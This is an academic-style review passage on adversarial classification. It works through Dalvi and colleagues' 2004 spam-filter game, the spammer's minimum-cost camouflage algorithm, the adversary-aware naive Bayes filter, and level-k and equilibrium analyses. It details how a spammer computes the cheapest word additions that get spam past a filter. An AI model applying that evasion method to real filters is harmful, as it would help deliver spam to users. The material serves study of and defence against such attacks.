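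So the real obstacle is the number of instances, not the doubly exponential number of classifiers, since no computer can solve a linear program with 18 quadrillion unknowns. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) avoids this problem in a related game by describing the defender's equilibrium strategy with one number for each type of attacker, however many features there are. In that game, as in Dritsoula and colleagues', the attacker can choose any instance instead of incurring a penalty for modifying an existing one.

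### Does the lack of data rule out equilibrium?

The 2004 sequence needs probabilities too. To choose $C_1$, the classifier must estimate how often the adversary would start from each malicious instance that it could have turned into the observed one. Dalvi and colleagues take these estimates from naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. For 54 words, naive Bayes needs only 108 word frequencies and the overall share of spam. An equilibrium calculation could use the same estimates, with the same errors.

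Roussillon and Loiseau's training method requires even less prior knowledge. With enough labelled examples, it very probably finds an exact equilibrium strategy for the defender, who doesn't need to know beforehand how legitimate data is distributed. The defender still has to know what each attack in the sample would be worth to each type of attacker.

Both methods normally require complete information as well. Dalvi and colleagues admit that the players are unlikely to have it in practice, but think each side could make a rough guess.

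### Does the 2004 model avoid assuming optimal play?

There is good reason to doubt that real adversaries play equilibrium strategies. Brückner and colleagues argue that doing so is rational only if both sides move simultaneously, know each other's cost functions and options, and minimise their own costs, and if the game has exactly one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria and each player picks a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. The 2004 sequence avoids this coordination problem because the classifier responds to one predicted attack.

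But the classifier makes this prediction by assuming that the adversary responds optimally to $C_0$. In the "meeting" example, a spammer who changed nothing would get all 60 messages past $C_1$, and the classifier would total −90, compared with 55 under the equilibrium mix. If the spammer added the word to every message, the classifier would total 30 with $C_1$ and −5 with the equilibrium mix. $C_1$ is the best choice only if the classifier expects the spammer to add the word more than 11 times out of 12. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries will often act suboptimally, and leave the problem to future work.

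They also overstate their claim that standard game theory gives no guidance against such opponents. A minimax strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. In the example, the classifier can guarantee itself 20 by blocking everything, though no email provider would want such a filter. Roussillon and Loiseau show that in their game the defender's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, so it guarantees that minimum even if the attacker plays badly.

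Both approaches therefore assume an adversary that optimises, but in the 2004 model it optimises against a filter that the classifier has already replaced.

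## The adversary's move when it believes the classifier is unaware

The adversary's plan in the 2004 game, $A_1$, is a best response to the initial filter $C_0$. Dalvi and colleagues derive it from two assumptions. The first is complete information, meaning that both players know the measurement costs $V_i$, the costs of change $W_i$, both utility functions and the trained naive Bayes model. Knowing the model means knowing which features the filter measures, how common spam is, and how often each feature value occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The second is that the adversary believes the classifier is unaware of the adversary, and so expects $C_0$ to classify its messages.

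An unaware provider knows that spam exists, since it trained its filter on spam, but it doesn't expect anyone to alter messages in response to the filter. It therefore builds the filter as if $A(x) = x$ for every message.

### Full knowledge and a false belief

The assumption of complete information is consistent with the assumption that the spammer believes the provider is unaware only if the spammer doesn't realise that information is complete. $W_i$ is the cost of altering a message, so a provider that knows $W_i$ also knows that somebody might alter messages. A spammer who believes the provider is unaware of this must therefore believe that it does not know $W_i$, which is false under complete information.

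The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls a fact mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. The fact is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. For example, every student in a class may know that the instructor will be late while thinking nobody else knows. If one of them says so aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge. In the 2004 game, the costs and utilities are only mutual knowledge, and the spammer resembles a student who thinks nobody else has heard.

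Later critics describe the game differently. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* says the game relies on common knowledge, which it describes as unrealistic in security. The 2020 review *Adversarial Machine Learning* makes the same objection, but defines common knowledge as each player knowing the other's parameters, which is only mutual knowledge by the encyclopedia's definition. If the players had common knowledge in the strict sense, the spammer would know that the provider knows about tampering, and the second assumption would fail.

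The players in the 2004 game can miss an equilibrium because the adversary is wrong about which filter the classifier will use, not because they lack common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, begin by observing that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. None of this has to be common knowledge. The 2004 classifier meets all three conditions, but the adversary meets only the first two. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the players can still reach an equilibrium by accident, as they do when every disguise costs the adversary more than it earns.

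Hypergame theory deals with players who view the same game differently. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) calls a hypergame second-level if at least one player is aware that others may view the game differently. The spammer meets this condition because it thinks the provider sees a game with no spammer in it. In a third-level hypergame, a player also models what another player believes about someone's view of the game, as the provider does when it works out what the spammer thinks the provider believes. In level-k terms, the unaware filter is level 0 and the spammer, who best responds to it, is level 1.

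The review *Adversarial Machine Learning* says that attackers almost never have the complete knowledge of a system that a "white-box" attack assumes, except perhaps when they are insiders. It finds this assumption more useful when the classifier moves first and the attacker has time to study it. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, also call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic, and study attackers who have to learn about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology still classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge in its 2025 taxonomy, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

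A spammer can know everything about a filter without knowing whether the provider will replace it. The 2004 paper assumes that the spammer has full knowledge of the filter and expects no replacement. This is a little odd, because a spammer able to obtain a provider's word frequencies and its losses from false positives would probably also have noticed that providers update their filters. The assumption makes more sense for a spammer who has a stolen copy of an old filter, or who is attacking a provider that has never responded before.

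### The score that the adversary has to lower

Naive Bayes treats features as independent within each class, so the logarithm of the odds that a message is spam is a sum:

$$LO(x) = \ln\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}.$$

The sum runs over the features the filter measures, and $LO(x_i)$ is the term for feature $i$. Suppose a word occurs in 4% of spam and 16% of legitimate mail. If a message contains the word, its term is $\ln(0.04/0.16) \approx -1.39$. If not, the term is $\ln(0.96/0.84) \approx 0.13$. Adding the word therefore lowers the log-odds by about 1.52, whatever else the message contains. The spammer can work out the effect of each change separately and add them up.

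The filter blocks a message if blocking has the higher expected utility:

$$u_C(+,+)P(+\mid x) + u_C(+,-)P(-\mid x) > u_C(-,+)P(+\mid x) + u_C(-,-)P(-\mid x).$$

Collecting the terms for each class and taking logarithms gives a threshold for the log-odds:

$$LO(x) > LT = \ln\frac{u_C(-,-) - u_C(+,-)}{u_C(+,+) - u_C(-,+)}.$$

If the filter's utility is 1 for each correct label, −1 for missed spam and −10 for blocked legitimate mail, the threshold is $\ln(11/2) = \ln 5.5 \approx 1.70$. The filter then blocks a message only if the estimated probability of spam is above 5.5/6.5, or about 85%. (The notation table in the 2004 paper leaves out the logarithm, but the derivation includes it.)

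The *gap* is the amount by which a message exceeds the threshold, $gap(x) = LO(x) - LT$. If it is positive, the filter blocks the message, and the spammer has to lower the log-odds by at least that much. An email with log-odds of 4.0 has an estimated 98.2% probability of being spam, and its gap is 4.0 − 1.70 = 2.30. The gap depends on the provider's losses as well as on the email, as the three penalties from the 2004 experiments show:

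| Utility of blocking a legitimate email | Threshold | Probability of spam needed to block | Gap for an email with log-odds 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.70 | 84.6% | 2.30 |
| −100 | 3.92 | 98.1% | 0.08 |
| −1000 | 6.22 | 99.8% | −2.22 (already delivered) |

The more a provider wants to avoid blocking legitimate mail, the less a spammer has to change. Complete information therefore has to include the classifier's utilities. A spammer who knew every word frequency but not the penalty for blocking legitimate mail would not know how many words to add.

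### Finding the cheapest change

The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Let $\delta_{i,x_i'}$ be 1 if the spammer changes feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\Delta_{i,x_i'} = LO(x_i) - LO(x_i')$ be the amount by which that change lowers the log-odds. The problem is then an integer program, a linear optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

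$$\min \sum_i \sum_{x_i'} W_i(x_i, x_i')\,\delta_{i,x_i'}$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \sum_{x_i'} \Delta_{i,x_i'}\,\delta_{i,x_i'} \ge gap(x), \qquad \sum_{x_i'} \delta_{i,x_i'} \le 1 \text{ for each } i, \qquad \delta_{i,x_i'} \in \{0,1\}.$$

The first constraint ensures that the filter delivers the altered message, and the second allows each feature only one new value. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the *minimum cost camouflage* of $x$, or $MCC(x)$.

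Suppose the spammer can add three words to the email with a gap of 2.30. They lower the log-odds by 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and each has a cost of 1. The first two together lower the log-odds by 2.5, which is enough, at a cost of 2. No single word or other pair is enough, and adding all three would cost 3. The spammer therefore adds the first two words, which bring the log-odds down to 1.5. The estimated probability of spam is still about 82%, but the filter delivers the email because that is below 85%.

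With three words there are only eight combinations to check, but with 50 there are about $10^{15}$. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the input. Dalvi and colleagues show this by reduction from the 0–1 knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. The items correspond to the words the spammer leaves out. The three words could lower the log-odds by 3.0 in total and the spammer needs 2.30, so it can leave out words worth at most 0.70 in total. It wants to leave out the set that saves the most money, so the log-odds are the weights, the savings are the values, and 0.70 is the weight limit. Only the third word is within that limit, so the spammer leaves it out.

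The problem is easy if every word costs the same, because the spammer can add the most effective words first until the gap closes. When costs differ, this rule can fail even if the spammer ranks words by effect per unit of cost. Suppose each character costs 0.1, and the spammer can choose between a 10-letter word that lowers the log-odds by 1.5 and a 17-letter word that lowers them by 2.4. The shorter word has more effect per character, so the spammer adds it first. It does not close the gap of 2.30, so the spammer has to add the longer word too, for a total cost of 2.7. The longer word alone would have closed the gap at a cost of 1.7.

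Dalvi and colleagues deal with this by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers. Let $F(i, w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by at least $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. If $w \le 0$, nothing remains to be done and $F(i, w) = 0$. If $w > 0$ but there are no features left, the task is impossible and $F(0, w) = \infty$. Otherwise,

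$$F(i, w) = \min_{x_i'} \big[\, W_i(x_i, x_i') + F(i-1,\; w - \Delta_{i,x_i'}) \,\big],$$

where the options include leaving feature $i$ as it is, at no cost and with no effect. The algorithm considers only values that do not raise the log-odds.

In units of 0.1, the email's gap is 23 and the three words are worth 15, 10 and 5. For the third word, the algorithm compares two options:

- Without it, the first two words have to cover all 23 units. They cover 25, so $F(2, 23) = 2$.
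- With it, the spammer pays 1 and the first two words have to cover the remaining 18 units. This still takes both of them, so the total is $1 + F(2, 18) = 3$.

The answer is $F(3, 23) = 2$, the same as before. The algorithm stores the list of changes for each value so that it can recover the changes as well as their cost.

For a gap of $G$ units, the running time is at most proportional to $G$ times the number of possible feature values. A thousand yes-or-no features and a gap of 23 units give about 46,000 steps, far fewer than the $2^{1000}$ possible combinations. This is consistent with the hardness result because the running time grows with $G$ itself, rather than with the number of digits needed to write it. Rounding to thousandths instead of tenths would make the answer more precise but take about a hundred times as long. A spammer could round the gap up and the effects of the words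 down so that rounding errors don't get the message blocked.

### When a change is not worth its cost

Getting a blocked message delivered raises the adversary's utility by $\Delta u_A = u_A(-,+) - u_A(+,+)$, which is 20 in the spam experiments. The adversary's complete strategy is

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} MCC(x) & \text{if } C_0(x) = + \text{ and } W(x, MCC(x)) < \Delta u_A, \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

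The spammer sends a message unchanged if $C_0$ already delivers it or if the lowest-cost disguise costs at least as much as delivery is worth. In the example, delivery is worth 20 and the disguise costs 2, so the spammer disguises the email and expects to earn 20 − 2 = 18. If delivery were worth only 1.50, the spammer would send the email unchanged and let the filter block it.

Some messages are so obviously spam that the adversary can skip the calculation. Dalvi and colleagues show that $A(x) = x$ whenever

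$$\max_{i,x_i'} \frac{\Delta_{i,x_i'}}{W_i(x_i, x_i')} < \frac{gap(x)}{\Delta u_A}.$$

The left side is the largest reduction in log-odds per unit of cost. If changes at that rate, with a total cost equal to the full value of delivery, would not close the gap, no set of changes can be worthwhile. In the example, the best rate is 1.5 per word, so the test would rule out only emails with a gap above 30. It would not rule out an email with a gap of 3.3, even though the three words lower the log-odds by only 3.0 in total and so could not close that gap.

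The adversary can also shorten its search when several new values of a feature have the same cost, because it needs to consider only the one that lowers the log-odds most. For example, if a spammer can replace a word with any of six synonyms at the same cost, the spammer can ignore five of them.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the attack on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the naive Bayes filter missed 94 spam messages before the adversary altered any messages.

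| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by $C_0$, out of 481 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 |
| Add words at a cost of 1 each | 481 |
| Add words at a cost of 0.1 per character | 477 |
| Replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each | 408 |

The filter blocked two legitimate messages in every case, because the adversary does not alter legitimate mail. Planning an attack took under 5 milliseconds per email on average when all changes cost the same, and about half a second when the cost depended on word length. These results are for a spammer who knows the filter exactly. The legitimate mail came from a single mailing list on a specialised subject, which probably made it easier to find words the filter strongly associated with legitimate messages.

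### What the belief does

The adversary's utility depends on the filter that labels its messages. Because the adversary believes this filter is $C_0$, it can treat the provider's choice as a known function and solve a one-player optimisation problem, without considering what the provider expects or how the provider will respond.

The attack can look worthwhile even if the adversary isn't certain that the classifier is unaware. In *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) have the adversary assign a probability $p$ to the classifier labeling the altered message malicious. The 2004 adversary in effect sets $p = 0$ for any message that $C_0$ would deliver. In the example, adding the two words earns the spammer $20(1-p) - 2$ on average, while an unaltered email earns nothing if the filter is sure to block it, so adding them is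 better as long as $p$ is below 0.9. A spammer who thought there was a 50% chance that the provider had retrained its filter to catch the two words would still expect to earn 8. Other words might do better against a retrained filter, but to find them the spammer would have to predict the retraining, which would make the problem a game again.

If the provider has already retrained the filter, the spammer's calculation is wrong. Suppose the new filter has learned from mail in which the two added words are as common in spam as in legitimate messages. Their terms in the sum are then zero, so adding them has no effect. If the rest of the model is unchanged, the email's log-odds stay close to 4.0, the filter blocks it, and the spammer loses 2 instead of earning the expected 18.

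Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, describe the 2004 adversary's belief that the classifier is unaware as a simplification. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) discuss the 2004 method as one of the few designed for yes-or-no features, and object that some of these methods assume an adversary who does not respond optimally. The 2004 adversary responds optimally, but only to $C_0$.

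If the provider kept updating its filter, the adversary would still be out of date after replacing $C_0$ with a newer filter in its calculation. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated play, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model in each round on the outputs of the previous round's filter, and so was always one filter behind. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) studies people who are out of date because they cannot see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted combination of past ones.

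## The classifier's move when it anticipates that adversary

In the 2004 game, the spammer plans an attack on $C_0$, a filter that the provider is about to replace. The provider knows all the inputs to the spammer's calculation, so it can repeat the calculation for any message and predict the disguise. Dalvi and colleagues use these predictions to derive $C_1$, the filter that earns the provider the most if the predictions are correct.

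### Three more assumptions

The derivation needs three assumptions on top of complete information and the spammer's false belief:

- The adversary plays $A_1$, its optimal attack on $C_0$.
- The training data are clean, meaning that nobody tampered with the messages from which the provider estimated its probabilities.
- The costs of change obey the triangle inequality, $W_i(x_i, x_i'') \le W_i(x_i, x_i') + W_i(x_i', x_i'')$. Changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it by way of a third value. Every real change also costs something.

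An email provider would have trouble getting clean data, because most of the spam it has collected was probably written to get past some earlier filter. Its estimates therefore already describe disguised spam, and the new filter would allow for a second disguise on top of the first.

The assumption of an optimal attack is also doubtful. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues that people who adjust their features to get a favourable decision don't respond optimally, for example because they weigh costs and benefits unequally and misjudge probabilities. A spammer who lets a program pick the words may be less prone to these errors, but in the 2004 model even a small departure from the optimal attack can get spam past $C_1$.

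### The adversary-aware rule

When a message $x'$ arrives, naive Bayes needs four numbers: the shares of spam and legitimate mail, $P(+)$ and $P(-)$, and the probability of seeing $x'$ in each class, $P(x' \mid +)$ and $P(x' \mid -)$. The spammer doesn't alter legitimate mail, and a disguised spam message is still a spam message, so three of the four stay the same. Only $P(x' \mid +)$ changes. Its new value is the total probability of all the original spam messages that the spammer would send as $x'$:

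$$P_A(x' \mid +) = \sum_{x \ne x',\; A_1(x) = x'} P(x \mid +) \;+\; I(x')\,P(x' \mid +).$$

The sum covers messages that the spammer would turn into $x'$, and the last term covers spam that already looked like $x'$. $I(x')$ is 1 if the spammer would send such a message unchanged and 0 if the spammer would disguise it as something else.

The provider then compares expected utilities as it did for $C_0$. Writing $P_+ = P(+)P_A(x' \mid +)$ and $P_- = P(-)P(x' \mid -)$, it blocks the message if

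$$u_C(+,+)P_+ + u_C(+,-)P_- \;>\; u_C(-,+)P_+ + u_C(-,-)P_-.$$

(The pseudocode in the 2004 paper has $u_C(-,+)$ in place of $u_C(+,-)$ on the left. With the utilities from the spam experiments, a programmer who copied it would block every message more likely to be spam than not, whatever the penalty for blocking legitimate mail.)

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. Let $R(x')$ be the combined probability of the messages that the spammer would turn into $x'$, divided by the probability of $x'$ itself in untampered spam. The odds that $x'$ is spam are then

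$$e^{LO(x')}\,\big(I(x') + R(x')\big),$$

and the threshold is the same as before, which is 5.5 when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 10.

In the example from the previous section, the spammer added two words to an email and lowered its log-odds from 4.0 to 1.5. The odds are then $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, below the threshold of 5.5, so $C_0$ delivers it. Suppose the spam that the spammer would change into this email is three times as common as spam that already has this form. Counting both raises the odds to about $4.48 \times (1 + 3) \approx 17.9$, so $C_1$ blocks the email.

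A factor of three would be right if each of the two words occurred in half of all spam. Four versions of the email would then be equally common in untampered spam: with both words, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. $C_0$ blocks the last three, so the spammer adds the missing words to all of them. Words that help a spammer are usually much rarer in spam than this. If each occurred in 10% of spam, the other three versions together would be 99 times as common as the version with both, and the odds would be about 450.

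| Added words in the email | Odds used by $C_0$ | $C_0$ | What the provider expects a spammer to do | Odds used by $C_1$ | $C_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.6 | Block | Add both | 0 | Deliver |
| Only the first | 12.2 | Block | Add the second | 0 | Deliver |
| Only the second | 20.1 | Block | Add the first | 0 | Deliver |
| Both | 4.5 | Deliver | Send it as it is | 17.9 | Block |

$C_1$ reverses every decision in the table. The provider expects no spammer to send any of the first three versions, so it concludes that any such email must be legitimate. As a result, $C_1$ no longer blocks legitimate emails that look like spam. But a spammer who adds only one of the two words gets past $C_1$ with an email that $C_0$ would have stopped.

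### Finding the originals

To calculate $R(x')$, the provider has to find every message that the spammer would turn into $x'$. Even 54 yes-or-no features give far too many candidates to check one at a time for each incoming email. Dalvi and colleagues prove two results that narrow the search.

An optimal spammer never makes an unnecessary change, so undoing any feature change that produced $x'$ must push the message back over the threshold. Suppose the email in the example arrives with a third word, which lowers its log-odds from 1.5 to 1.0. The email would get past $C_0$ without that word, so an optimal spammer would not have added it. The provider can therefore ignore every possible original that lacks the third word.

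The other result uses the triangle inequality. Suppose $x'$ is the lowest-cost disguise for some original. Then $x'$ is also the lowest-cost disguise for a partly changed version, in which the spammer has made only some of the changes. If another disguise had a lower cost from the partly changed version, the spammer could go from the original to that version and then to the other disguise for less than the cost of $x'$. By the triangle inequality, going there directly would cost no more, so $x'$ would not be the lowest-cost disguise for the original.

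The provider can therefore start by undoing one change at a time. If the spammer would not turn the resulting message back into $x'$, the provider can rule out every original that involves undoing that change. An email with ten suspicious words has 1,023 possible originals that lack one or more of those words. If only four of the words pass the test on their own, 15 of those originals remain.

Dalvi and colleagues state that the costs in all three of the 2004 attack scenarios satisfy the triangle inequality. But substituting synonyms from a thesaurus can violate it. For example, a spammer might be able to replace "free" with "gratuitous" and "gratuitous" with "needless", but not "free" with "needless". The search could then miss some originals.

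Often the provider doesn't need the exact value of $R(x')$. Let $G$ be the set of features that pass the single-change test. For each of them, let $r_i$ be the probability in untampered spam of $x'$ with feature $i$ changed back, divided by the probability of $x'$. (If a feature has several possible earlier values, $r_i$ adds them up.) Then

$$\sum_{i \in G} r_i \;\le\; R(x') \;\le\; \prod_{i \in G} (1 + r_i) - 1.$$

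The lower bound counts only the originals that differ from $x'$ in one feature. The upper bound counts every combination, including some that the spammer would have disguised differently. If the lower bound is enough to put the odds over the threshold, the provider can block the message. If even the upper bound is not enough, the provider can deliver it. In the example, $r_1 = r_2 = 1$, so $R$ is between 2 and 3, and even the lower bound gives odds of about 13.4, above the threshold of 5.5. If only the upper bound puts the odds over the threshold and $G$ is small, the provider can check every combination. Dalvi and colleagues found that the lower bound alone worked well in practice, and their filter took under 5 milliseconds per email.

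### The 2004 experiments

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam and on a second collection, Email-Data, which has 642 legitimate messages, all about conferences or jobs, and 789 spam messages. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which they split each collection into ten parts and tested the filters on each part after training them on the other nine.

The simulated spammer added words at a fixed cost, added words at a cost per character, or replaced words with synonyms. The table shows how many of Ling-Spam's 481 spam messages each filter missed at each of the three penalties for blocking a legitimate email.

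| Attack and filter | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, naive Bayes | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Added words, naive Bayes | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Added words, aware filter | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Added words priced by length, naive Bayes | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Added words priced by length, aware filter | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Synonyms, naive Bayes | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Synonyms, aware filter | 164 | 196 | 229 |

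When the spammer added words, the aware filter missed almost exactly as many messages as naive Bayes had missed before the attack. It was less successful when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, plausibly because most words have only a few synonyms, so fewer original messages could have produced each disguised one and the odds that it is spam rise less.

The aware filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym scenario at the lowest penalty. Naive Bayes blocked two at a penalty of 10 and one at the higher penalties. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the spammer's changes can help the provider here, for the reason shown in the email example.

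The counts are too small to conclude much about false positives, though false positives have a large effect on the scores. At a penalty of 1,000, the average utility per email calculated from these counts is 0.54 for naive Bayes before any attack and 0.89 for the aware filter against added words. Nearly all of this difference comes from the one legitimate email that naive Bayes blocked.

On Email-Data, where more than half the messages are spam, the attacks pushed the average utility of naive Bayes below zero. The aware filter still caught a large share of the spam and was accurate on legitimate mail. To simulate ordinary drift, Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data. Both did only slightly worse than when trained on Email-Data.

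### When the spammer does something else

The simulated spammer in these experiments runs the same algorithm that the aware filter uses to predict the spammer's moves. The experiments therefore show how much a correct prediction helps the filter, but they do not test whether real spammers behave as predicted.

The paper reports no results for the aware filter, $C_1$, on unaltered spam, but some follow from the filter's rule. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes blocked 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack, and in the added-words scenario the spammer found a worthwhile disguise for all 387. The provider therefore expects never to see these messages in their original form. If a spammer sent them unaltered, $C_1$ would deliver all of them, performing far worse than naive Bayes.

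Naveiro and colleagues tested a milder kind of wrong prediction. Their spammer could add at most one word. One classifier treated a single predicted attack as certain, as the 2004 rule does. The other assigned probabilities to different attacks, to allow for uncertainty about the spammer's estimates of how likely each altered message was to be blocked. When those estimates were close to what the classifiers assumed, the two did about equally well. When they were further off, the classifier that relied on one predicted attack was less accurate than the other, whose accuracy stayed above 87% in every test.

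Their more cautious classifier was also more accurate on altered mail than naive Bayes was on unaltered mail. As in the 2004 experiments, this was mainly because it blocked less legitimate mail, and the result depends on spammers altering nearly everything they send.

### Level-k reasoning

The three steps of the 2004 game fit level-k reasoning, a model from behavioural game theory. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and each higher-level player best responds to an opponent one level below. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019), a level-2 bidder thinks the opponent is a level-1 thinker who believes the bidder is at level 0. The provider in the 2004 game believes the same about the spammer.

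| Level | Player | Choice | Whom the player expects to face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provider | $C_0$, trained as if nobody tampers | Nobody |
| 1 | Spammer | $A_1$, the cheapest worthwhile disguise | A provider using $C_0$ |
| 2 | Provider | $C_1$, the adversary-aware filter | A spammer using $A_1$ |
| 3 | Spammer | The best attack on $C_1$ | A provider using $C_1$ |

How players at higher levels behave depends on how the modeller defines level 0. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a variant of level-k reasoning, level-0 players usually choose at random. This assumption fits an email provider poorly, since even a provider unaware of the adversary trains its filter on real mail. In *Recursive Reasoning-Based Training-Time Adversarial Machine Learning*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2022) instead give level-0 players a "null strategy" of leaving the data unchanged. In their terms, a designer who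 uses the usual form of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, simulates an attacker who faces a level-0 defender.

A level-3 spammer expects $C_1$ and exploits the provider's confidence in its prediction. In the email example, its best attack is to send the original email without adding either word. $C_1$ delivers it, and the spammer earns the full 20, while a level-1 spammer loses 2.

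Level-3 spammers can also get messages delivered that level-1 spammers would give up on disguising. Suppose a message needs 25 extra words to get past $C_0$, at a cost of 1 each, and delivery is worth only 20. A level-1 spammer sends the message unaltered, and $C_1$ blocks it because the provider expects it in that form. A level-3 spammer adds six of the 25 words. Adding the other 19 would cost less than delivery is worth, so the provider expects any spammer to add them. $C_1$ therefore assigns the unfinished version zero probability of being spam and delivers it, and the spammer earns 14. Dalvi and colleagues leave the general problem of finding the best attack on an adversary-aware filter to future work.

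If the provider anticipated this too, it would move to level 4. In the "meeting" example, where the spammer can add one word to make spam look legitimate, a level-3 spammer adds nothing and the provider's best response is $C_0$. The choices then repeat every four levels, so an observer can't work out a player's level from them. Unaltered spam, for example, might come from a spammer who has never thought about filters or from a level-3 spammer. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that many standard games have this problem.

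#### Getting the level right

A higher-level filter is not always better. In the "meeting" example, $C_1$ is the best filter against a level-1 spammer but the worst against one who changes nothing, whether out of ignorance or calculation. *Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (2025) uses the term "cognitive mismatch" for this kind of error, in which one player is wrong about how the other reasons.

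Other work also finds that players gain from reasoning one level above their opponents. *R2-B2* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated games, such as one between an attacker who alters images and a defender who transforms them before a model classifies them. It proves that a player at level 2 or above who reasons exactly one level higher than the opponent learns to play well more quickly than one who doesn't reason about the opponent at all. In *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018) had learning programs play a repeated game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down. One adaptive opponent exploited a level-1 learner but lost to a level-2 learner.

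Chen and colleagues, however, report that their level-k players can also do well against opponents at lower levels. Their attackers and defenders make small changes to training images, and players at higher levels use more detailed information about how the model will respond. Extra levels probably refine the same defence in their setting, whereas they reverse it in the spam example.

*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which people rarely reason beyond level 2, except in highly structured games such as chess. *General Social Agents* (2025) gives a standard estimate for the cognitive hierarchy model, in which level 1 is the most common and 90% of players are between levels 0 and 3. This gives some support to a provider that prepares for level-1 spammers. But the estimates come from experimental games, while spammers can see which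 messages arrive and try again, so even without deep reasoning they may end up sending what a level-3 spammer would send.

The cognitive hierarchy model also suggests a more cautious filter, because its players best respond to a mixture of all lower levels. Suppose three-quarters of the spam in the "meeting" example comes from level-1 spammers and the rest from spammers who change nothing. $C_0$ and $C_1$ both average 0 against this mixture, so the provider gains nothing by moving from level 0 to level 2.

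### Responding to the last attack or preparing for the next

$C_1$ is the best filter against an attack on $C_0$. A provider could instead look for the filter that does best against the attack that the filter itself will provoke. If $A_C$ is the spammer's best response to a filter $C$, the two problems are

$$C_1 = \arg\max_C\, U_C(C, A_{C_0}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^* = \arg\max_C\, U_C(C, A_C).$$

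In the problem on the left, the provider compares all filters on the same altered mail. In the one on the right, the mail changes with the filter, so the provider has to work out a new attack for every filter it considers. The difference is large in the "meeting" example:

| Filter | Provider's total against the attack on $C_0$ | Provider's total against the attack on this filter |
|---|---|---|
| $C_0$: block mail without the word | −30 | −30 |
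| $C_1$: block mail with the word | 30 | −90 |
| Block everything | 20 | 20 |
| Deliver everything | −20 | −20 |

$C_1$ is the best of the four against the old attack and the worst against a new one. Blocking everything is the best fixed choice against a spammer who adapts, but only because the example has a single feature and a low penalty for blocking legitimate mail.

Research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they are meant to predict, draws a similar distinction. A model is performatively optimal if it does best on the data it brings about, which corresponds to $C^*$. It is performatively stable if retraining on those data would give the same model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated retraining settles on a stable model under certain conditions, but according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property implies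 the other. In the "meeting" example, none of the four filters is stable, and repeated retraining would alternate between $C_0$ and $C_1$.

With the 2004 method, the provider calculates from clean data what the altered spam will look like, so it can replace $C_0$ before the attack begins instead of waiting for altered spam to arrive, as ordinary retraining requires. The benefit depends on how long the spammer keeps attacking the old filter.

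## Solving the game when neither side sees the other's move

When the spammer and the filter's designer each expect the other to adapt, neither can treat the other's choice as fixed. If they also cannot see each other's current choice, the game is static, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues (2012) give conditions under which such a game has exactly one equilibrium, and two methods for computing it.

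### The case for a static model

Email providers and credit card companies do not publish full descriptions of their security measures. Brückner and colleagues therefore think leader–follower models are usually too pessimistic in assuming that the adversary has full information about the classifier. But a spammer can learn a lot about an unpublished filter by sending test messages. Their argument is strongest where testing is slow or expensive, or where the filter changes before anyone can learn much about it.

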